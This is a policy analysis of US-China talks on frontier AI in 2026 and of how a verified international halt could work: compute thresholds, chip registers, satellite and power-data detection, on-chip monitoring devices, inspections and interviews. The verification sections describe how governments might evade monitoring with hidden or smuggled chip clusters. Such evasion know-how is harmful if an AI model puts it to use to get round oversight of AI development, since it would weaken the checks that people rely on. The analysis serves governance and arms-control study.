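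Officials held a first round of AI talks in the United States shortly before the summit, as part of their regular trade negotiations. Xi then visited the country from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, each government published its own list of results instead of a joint text.

The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". It also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The seventh of eight points on the Chinese list also covers the dialogue and the incident channel, but it calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and does not mention a new name for the technology, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables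 and understandings* (2026).

When reporters asked about the name, China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording". It neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the term, according to Mint. Both names refer to the same talks, so the disagreement has no practical effect. But it shows that the White House was willing to announce an agreement that Beijing wouldn't confirm, which is a reason to treat later American accounts with caution.

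The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither list mentions a halt, a slowdown or a limit on any model.

### The incident channel

The channel is the most concrete result so far, but when the White House announced it, Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business website, adds that Beijing hadn't made clear who would answer on its side. According to the commentary, the two governments will probably argue over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security. If Washington alone set the threshold, it could demand explanations from Beijing that it wouldn't itself have to give.

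Experts interviewed by VOA described what a working channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't share information it doesn't have. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks and says the two leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

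A different kind of accident may have nearly caused a crisis. According to a CNN report retold in the Huxiu commentary, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst rejected the chatbot's finding. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it wasn't familiar with the matter.

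The commentary suggests that this near miss led to the channel, because negotiators met two days after CNN published its report on 18 September. The timing is weak evidence, because the governments had been planning AI talks since at least July. But if the boarding had gone ahead, American officials could have used a channel to explain quickly that they had acted on a machine's mistake. A halt wouldn't have prevented that mistake, because it would leave existing chatbots in use.

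A channel is also useful only if the other government answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A government that had broken a halt would have even more reason not to answer.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In October, negotiators were working on the dialogue and on rules for reporting incidents, and hoped to include AI cooperation in the results of the next summit, according to the South China Morning Post, as cited by the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced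 models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne quotes him giving two versions of the pledge: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

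The broad version could affect missile defences that fire automatically because there is no time to ask anyone. But the narrow version would change very little, because neither government has said it wants AI to start a major operation by itself.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither that report nor the Reuters summary of the Chinese account, in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), mentions military decisions, so the pledge rests on Bessent's word. He may well be describing something Xi said at the meeting, since it would only extend the position China took on nuclear weapons in Lima. But Beijing could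 easily deny a promise it never published. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

On the day of the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI but "didn't get into the definition" of what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, he told reporters "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details of what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

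So "minimum guardrails" doesn't yet refer to any particular rule. It could come to mean the military pledge, shared testing practices or something else. It is unlikely to mean a halt, since Trump said on the same day as the NBC interview that he wouldn't allow strong rules that suppress AI.

The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Most of what officials and analysts have said about that meeting concerns tariffs, the trade truce and chips. As of 28 November, neither government had announced a plan to define the guardrails at the meeting.

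### How far the commitments go

A halt needs at least four things that these meetings could have begun to supply.

| What a halt needs | What existed by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A shared definition of the danger | Partly: both governments want AI under human control, but they haven't defined losing it |
| A cap on capability or compute | None |
| Verification | None, though Bessent expected officials to compare ways of testing models |
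| A response to violations | None: the incident channel would carry warnings, not penalties |

The exchange on testing could matter most. Governments can't enforce a cap on capability unless they measure capability in roughly the same way, and they could start learning to do that before agreeing on a cap. But comparing test methods is very different from letting the other country's officials test a model.

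The Center for American Progress, which wants the two countries to discuss a slowdown, asked for much less than a halt before the September talks. It proposed five results:

- **An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.** The governments agreed to this in principle, as the incident channel.
- **A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down.** They didn't announce one. After the summit, Bessent named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible topics for later talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.
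- **A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.** They planned another exchange for November, but its stated subject was risks and benefits in general.
- **A declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public.** Neither government's September list reported one.
- **A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control.** Each government published its own list, and neither list used the phrase.

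The Center also wanted the Americans to open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and to take questions from the Chinese. With a specific case to discuss, the two sides could have found out whether they meant the same thing by "loss of control."

The governments accepted the proposals for talks but none of those that might have committed them to slowing down. The most surprising omission is the declaration on research, which would have required little of either government. The Center argues that better control methods give no country a lasting advantage, and that Americans would be safer if Chinese developers used them too. But negotiators had only a few weeks, so they may have left the declaration out more for lack of time than for lack of interest.

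### Trade, chips and Taiwan

In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Diplomats call it linkage when progress on one subject depends on a dispute about another.

AI has been tied to other disputes throughout. At the Lima meeting, where Xi agreed to the nuclear statement, he also criticised Biden's technology controls. China's Commerce Ministry describes the September 2026 talks as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. Bessent leads both the trade and AI talks for the United States. This arrangement helps because the trade teams meet often and their leaders can reach both presidents, but if the trade talks collapsed, the AI talks could end too.

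The US-China trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Beijing could respond by limiting exports of rare earths or other minerals.

Taiwan poses a similar risk. Before the September summit, Trump held back an arms package worth about $14 billion for the island and called it a "very good negotiating chip", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. If he approves it, Beijing may suspend talks, as it did in 2024. In Shenzhen, Xi again warned Trump about Taiwan.

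Disputes over other issues don't always stop AI diplomacy, though. Xi endorsed the nuclear statement only four months after China suspended the arms control talks, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new chip rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of preventing further export controls. If so, China has a reason to keep talking during a dispute, but it may want the AI dialogue partly to protect its access to chips.

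Linking a halt to other disputes would be most dangerous after the agreement took effect. Under MIRI's plan, either country could veto inspections, so China could block them in response to an arms sale, and the United States could do the same in a dispute over minerals. But a halt would be harder to give up than a round of talks. China lost little in 2024 by suspending negotiations that had barely begun, whereas abandoning a working halt would free American companies to resume building the systems China feared.

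### First steps or a ceiling

Singer argued on the eve of the May summit that talks have become possible because China now takes extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for such risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his own company's. Singer wants the two governments to begin with testing methods, such as how to organise "red teams" that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would withhold anything that could help the other side extract sensitive data or build a biological weapon. He thinks a global conversation about safety will need this foundation.

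Singer doesn't see this as the first stage of a longer process, though an advocate of a halt could. He wants guardrails against misuse that neither government can contain alone. He also rejects easing chip controls in exchange for safety promises. He considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable, and a halt would be a bargain on that scale.

Chris McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two governments can achieve in their present relationship. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the dangers and build some confidence. He and Singer agree that a narrow dialogue is worthwhile, although McGuire is more pessimistic about what could follow.

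So far, the record fits McGuire's view better, because the commitments are not getting more specific, as they should be if small steps were building towards limits. The clearest limit that both governments have published is still the 2024 one on nuclear weapons. The later agreements involve more frequent meetings between more senior people, but the terms of the incident channel and the guardrails remain vague. China has also "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the dialogue, according to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, which leaves the Americans to suggest most of the topics.

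But two months is a short time to judge a dialogue. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed their first limits on strategic missiles nearly nine years later, in May 1972. At that pace, the United States and China would agree on their first cap in 2035. A worse incident could speed them up. Trump's position has also already moved a little. Just before the September meeting, he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Eight weeks later, while announcing the guardrails, he said the technology "may be too super".

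## What each side would need to inspect and would refuse to show

Even if a worse incident pushed Washington and Beijing towards a cap, each would want proof that the other was keeping to it. Inspectors would have to know where the AI chips are, what their owners use them for, and whether anyone is continuing banned research. Chips are the easiest of these to check, and research is the hardest because a small team can do some of it on ordinary computers.

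Article V of the MIRI agreement gives each country 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country must register the location, type and number of the chips in these clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, from the factory to the data centre.

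Article IV bans training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of models that predate the agreement with more than 10²³. Permitted runs above 10²² need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and officials may examine the training code and data. Smaller runs need no permission. Article VII provides for continuous checks on how owners use registered chips. If inspectors can't tell whether a cluster is doing banned work, its owner must switch it off.

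Article VIII restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or produce training methods that would escape monitoring. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers and for American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

### Why small clusters can be left alone

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, which developers often use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, however. At 40% of full speed, sixteen H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second (16 × 990 trillion × 0.4) and would take about 158 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume a faster 8-bit format and chips running at 50% of full speed.

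On either estimate, 16 chips are too few to be a practical way to break the ban. The agreement can therefore exempt universities and small companies that have only a few chips, and inspectors don't have to look for every chip. Larger clusters are a more practical way to break the ban, as the table shows for H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
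|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set their limit at 10²⁷, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a study by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. Inspectors could ignore a secret site with 1,000 chips under that limit, but they would have to find it within a month if the limit were 10²⁴.

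Better algorithms weaken this reasoning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third every year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could finish the five-year job in about ten weeks, and a single chip could do it in three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

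A higher limit is easier to enforce at first but would have to come down. At the same rate of progress, a limit of 10²⁷ would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over six years to keep ruling out the same abilities, unless the research ban slowed progress. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that new development methods could make it less effective.

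### Satellites and power data

Satellites are the least intrusive way to look for chips, because they require no permission and show only the outsides of buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs cooling equipment that would look out of place on an ordinary building that size. In a test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of images but missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 chips if nobody has tried to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

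The figure of 10,000 comes from one public analysis that included few small sites. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment makes sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity records can narrow the search, since a data centre draws a large, steady load. Aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, so someone still has to visit to tell them apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is a manageable number to inspect.

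Governments could use these methods now without exposing model weights (the trained parameters) or trade secrets, though detailed power records could reveal activity at military bases. The methods also can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Chip records

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large facilities.

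Smuggled chips are a particular problem for Washington. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 10,000 of them could exceed MIRI's training limit in three days.

New chips are easier to track. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) estimated that only about three factories make the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could count everything that leaves them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now. But counting at TSMC's factories wouldn't cover the chips China makes for itself, so inspectors would also have to enter Chinese factories. The inspectors' reports would be valuable to American officials who are trying to hold those factories back.

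Most of the records already exist, but they expose commercial information, such as who buys from whom, and can show how much computing power an army has. Scher and colleagues expect countries to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. They allow two years to find the smallest clusters, although Article V sets a 120-day deadline for all clusters.

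### Devices on or beside the chips

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are doing without learning everything else about them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes several tools for this. Security features inside a chip could keep a protected log of its work. Outside the chip, network taps could record the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure their power use.

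A typical check would have four steps:

1. The owner declares which jobs the chips ran.
2. A device records a fingerprint of the data involved, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data.
3. A separate computer that both sides trust repeats a random sample of the jobs and compares the results with the fingerprints.
4. Inspectors check that the declared jobs account for all the power that the chips used.

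If everything matches, the chips had little capacity left for secret training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes processors that would issue such evidence as "receipts" showing how a model or an answer was produced. The open problems it acknowledges include how to verify that a declared input doesn't contain the results of undeclared work.

A cruder option is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips must exchange much more data to train a model together than to run a finished one, so slow connections would hinder large-scale training but still let customers use existing models. Scher warns that this would become less reliable if developers got better at training over slow connections.

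These devices could expose more than any satellite, because the data they handle may include model weights, training data and customers' conversations. Most designs try to give inspectors only the result of a check. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, a device records all traffic in and out of a data centre, and a secure computer examines the contents without showing them to the inspecting side. By itself, the device wouldn't directly prevent secret work inside the data centre, but it would make the results harder to get out.

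None of this is ready for use between rivals. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually rely on it, but they expect that determined cheats could get around the devices until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for on-chip features that could resist a capable government, and they knew of no significant progress since the estimate was published in 2024.

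Baker's team also limited its study to uses of thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 15 times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. The team's findings are therefore more encouraging for a limit of 10²⁷ than for MIRI's.

### Inspectors on site

Until the devices are ready, MIRI would rely on inspectors with regular access to the chips, who can count them, compare serial numbers with the register, and check seals and cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, already does similar work with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues.

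Inspectors can confirm that a machine is off more easily than they can confirm anything else. An idle chip reveals almost nothing about its owner's models, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable fallback if other checks fail. But a halt is supposed to leave existing AI in use, so most large data centres would stay on and inspectors would have to work out what the machines were being used for.

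The more a halt permits, the more intrusive inspections become. A data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an army at the same time, and its layout and security are sensitive even if inspectors never look at the data. MIRI's draft lets the most sensitive sites replace some physical access with automated checks. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might see this as unfair. These checks also use unfinished technology, and the draft would rely on it most at the sites where suspicion would be greatest.

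Once the council had approved a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, the host country would have 24 hours to let the team in. It would also need to have approved the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 such visits a year unless the council changed the number. That is probably enough to follow up good intelligence, but not to search a country the size of China or the United States.

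### Interviews and informants

Interviews are the most intrusive method on this list, because they give a foreign government access to people and what they know. They are also the main way to check compliance with a research ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Inspectors could talk to many of these people and notice if a group suddenly left their jobs without explanation.

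MIRI's draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee the interview, and few people would report a secret state project in front of an official. The draft therefore also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum abroad. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple, with good precedents, but think their success depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A new algorithm may need only a few researchers, so it could be harder to uncover this way than a secret data centre, which needs builders, electricians and suppliers.

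Interviews could also spread the knowledge that a halt is meant to contain. Inspectors must be experts to recognise banned research, so one who hears about a better training method could take the idea home. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

### What China would refuse

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "back doors", or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market under American export rules, and two weeks earlier it had said that Washington would let it resume sales. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips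 had back doors or kill switches.

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. In one common design, a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Such a check could show that a chip had left the region where its buyer was supposed to keep it, but not how anyone was using it.

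Beijing's complaint may have been partly commercial, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Even so, the same government would find it hard to accept American tracking devices in its data centres a few years later. MIRI's list of possible methods in Article VII includes features that would let the council disable chips remotely, which is close to what the regulator suspected Nvidia of building. China could veto a shutdown in the council, but a veto would not protect it if the chips also contained a secret way to disable them. Washington would have the same worry about monitoring features in Huawei's chips.

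China sought limits on arms-control inspections before it was concerned about chips. During the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which ended in 1996, Western governments wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's executive council voted to stop it. China wanted each inspection to require approval by a two-thirds majority. It also objected to inspections based on other countries' intelligence and preferred to rely on the treaty's own network of sensors. Under the compromise, at least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve an inspection, and a country may use lawfully gathered evidence from its own satellites and sensors. When China signed, it declared that it opposed using espionage to infringe a country's sovereignty.

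MIRI's voting rule would suit China better than the one China accepted in 1996, since no inspection could go ahead without its consent. China would find the rules on evidence harder to accept, because Article X treats intelligence gathered by governments as a key source, and Beijing could see its offer of asylum to informants as a way to recruit spies. But China has hosted hundreds of visits under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it doesn't reject inspectors on principle.

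### What the United States would refuse

American governments have often demanded strict inspections abroad while limiting them at home. As a recognised nuclear power, the United States doesn't have to accept IAEA inspections, but it has agreed to them on terms that exclude facilities of direct national security significance. A further protocol, in force since 2009, lets it refuse access to any activity, place or information with the same significance.

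Other countries lost little from these exclusions, because they already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons. Under a halt, the United States would itself have to give up the banned activity, and a secret government laboratory would be one of the first places China suspected. An exemption for national security sites would let each country exclude the projects that the other feared most.

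The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention sets similar limits. It lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives countries no such right over challenge inspections. The United States also forbids inspectors to send samples to foreign laboratories. MIRI's draft could satisfy the second limit, because it bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility. A presidential right of refusal would be harder to reconcile with access within 24 hours.

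Biological arms control is the closest parallel to a ban on AI research. In July 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Its delegate argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and that visits would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. An American official could make the same two arguments against interviews and auditors at AI laboratories. Both are weaker against counting chips, because chips are much easier to find than microbes.

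American companies also have reason to fear espionage. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. A model's weights are even more valuable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

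Such a theft would still do harm during a halt. If Chinese inspectors obtained the best American weights, China would immediately close its seven-month gap and could start from the frontier if the agreement collapsed. China has less to lose from the theft of weights because it already publishes those of many of its best models. It may be more worried about what inspectors could learn about its chip factories, its military and its controls on information.

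### What both might accept

Both countries already watch each other by satellite, and neither could stop the other. They could probably also exchange lists of data centres with more than 10,000 H100 chips, since their intelligence agencies likely know about most of them already. Visits to count chips and seal unused ones would expose little. Power meters and cameras outside the most sensitive rooms might be acceptable too, if both countries' engineers had checked the equipment.

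Network taps would take longer, because each side would want to inspect every part and nobody has yet tested them against a determined state. The two sides could start developing them together before any halt. Bessent expected an exchange on testing methods, and such an exchange would bring together some of the right people. The two sides seem much less likely to accept remote shutdown switches, open access to military computing, permanent foreign auditors in AI laboratories or private interviews with leading researchers.

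The acceptable methods would give each country good confidence about declared data centres that are switched off, but less about those still running, at least until the taps and sensors work. Each country could also be fairly confident that the other had no secret cluster of 100,000 chips, somewhat less confident about 10,000, and not confident at all about 1,000. This might be enough for a limit of 10²⁷ operations, which 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach, but it isn't enough for MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

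Using several methods together raises the chance of finding a secret site. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of finding it, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would succeed, which is more than was needed in the worked example to deter a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. In practice, the methods aren't fully independent, because a government that carefully hides a site from satellites will probably also choose its staff carefully.

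Confidence would also decline over time. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, after two years 10,000 secret chips could do in under 11 months what would have taken them eight years at the start. To keep the same assurance, the two governments would have to slow that progress by enforcing the research ban, or accept more intrusive inspections than they first agreed to. Enforcing the ban depends on interviews and informants, the methods both governments are most likely to resist.

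## American politics as a limit on any deal

An agreement with China would require an American president to want it, Congress to help carry it out, and later presidents to keep it. Trump has shown no interest in a halt. His opponents will control the Congress elected in November 2026, but Congress can't negotiate with Beijing in his place.

### What the administration has said

Bessent leads the AI talks with China, so his remarks are the closest thing to an American negotiating position. In June he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He made his "We can't pause" remark on 8 September at an event held by Breitbart News, a right-wing outlet, where he also said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if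 China wins the AI race*). The Straits Times report suggests he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. China had made no offer for him to answer.

Soon after the White House accord of 29 September, Bessent told Axios that warnings about human extinction were exaggerated and unhelpful, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad. Asked about AI executives who want regulation, he said they should slow down their own work if that was what they wanted.

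Trump was more dismissive. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). That month he also told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by speakerphone at a conference that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

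Trump's tone softened after his party lost the midterm elections. On 8 November, CBS asked him whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. "I don't mind guardrails," he answered, as quoted in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was open to working with Democrats on them, but he didn't want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no AI rules. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University replied in Global Times that China already has detailed AI rules, including some for AI agents and humanlike chatbots. It does, but none of those rules limits how capable a model may be.

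Trump prefers the voluntary accord to regulation. It sets no limit on capability and no legal penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump told reporters that week that the industry should largely regulate itself, since the Justice Department and the FBI could enforce existing laws. Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a transcript from the day of the signing, opens with a reporter asking who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, which the accord leaves to existing law.

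The administration has restrained American companies more than these statements suggest. The Center for American Progress describes a secret licensing system for frontier models. It says the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Washington did this without waiting for China. But because the rules are secret, neither Beijing nor Congress can check them. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish its framework so that lawmakers could use it when writing their own rules.

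### Why each capital says it can't stop

Bessent says the United States can't stop because China won't. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, has made a similar argument for China. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and that this was why it was pushing ahead. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but his view is close to its official complaint about American dominance.

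American rhetoric also affects the debate inside China. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called winning the race a national security imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting in Shanghai that month where a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

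Each side is predicting how the other would respond to an offer neither has made. The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China wouldn't join one. If that was his real reason, Chinese agreement could change his answer, although the Center concedes that it might not.

Trump's stated objection also leaves room for a mutual halt, since the United States wouldn't fall into "a deep second position" if China stopped too. The greater obstacle is that he thinks AI takeover is a hoax, so he would see little to gain from a halt even if China fully complied.

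### How the race argument took hold

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

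Government officials then took up the argument from companies. In 2021 a national commission chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out the next month, some administration officials came to believe that the first country to build AGI could gain permanent dominance.

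Trump's advisers used the same race to justify nearly the opposite policy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States would win if the world ran on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Companies also cited the race to oppose regulation at home. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

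People are clearly using the argument for other purposes as well, since it can support both withholding chips from China and selling them. Transformer, whose main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, also disputes the premise that China is seriously trying to build AGI. China's national AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state attempt to build AGI would require. Its planners compare AI to electricity and want it in factories and hospitals.

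The usual reply is that the rivalry is real, even if companies can exploit it. The best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, and the heads of several Chinese developers say they want to build AGI. American agencies accused some of these developers of distillation and said those developers might have acted "with Chinese government awareness".

Both accounts can be true, because China can compete hard in AI without its government having decided to pursue superintelligence. If the government has not decided to, it would give up less by accepting a ban, and Bessent's claim that China would never stop is weaker. But Chinese companies could still reach the frontier and go past it if the United States halted alone. The absence of a state project is therefore a reason to propose an agreement to Beijing, but it does not make an agreement unnecessary.

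### What legal form a deal could take

American law offers several ways to make an agreement, and the ones that are easiest to enter are also the easiest to leave.

| Form | Who must approve it | How the United States could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present (67 if all 100 vote) | In practice, a president can withdraw under the treaty's terms |
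| Agreement approved by law | The president and majorities in both houses | Much the same, but related domestic laws stay in force until Congress repeals them |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | The next president can drop it |
| Political commitment | The president alone | It binds no one legally, so either side can simply stop |

Every commitment the two presidents have made on AI so far, including the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, is political and not legally binding. Such commitments suit an exchange of testing methods, where neither side loses much if the other stops, but they would be a poor basis for a halt. China would be asked to freeze while behind, relying on the word of a president whose term ends in January 2029, and it has watched new US administrations abandon their predecessors' agreements on Iran and the climate.

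A president might not have the power to commit the United States to a halt by executive agreement. Under a 1961 arms control law, only a treaty or an act of Congress can oblige the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. Senators would surely argue that the law covers frontier AI. A halt would also have to bind private companies and let foreign inspectors onto their property, which would probably require legislation whatever form the agreement took.

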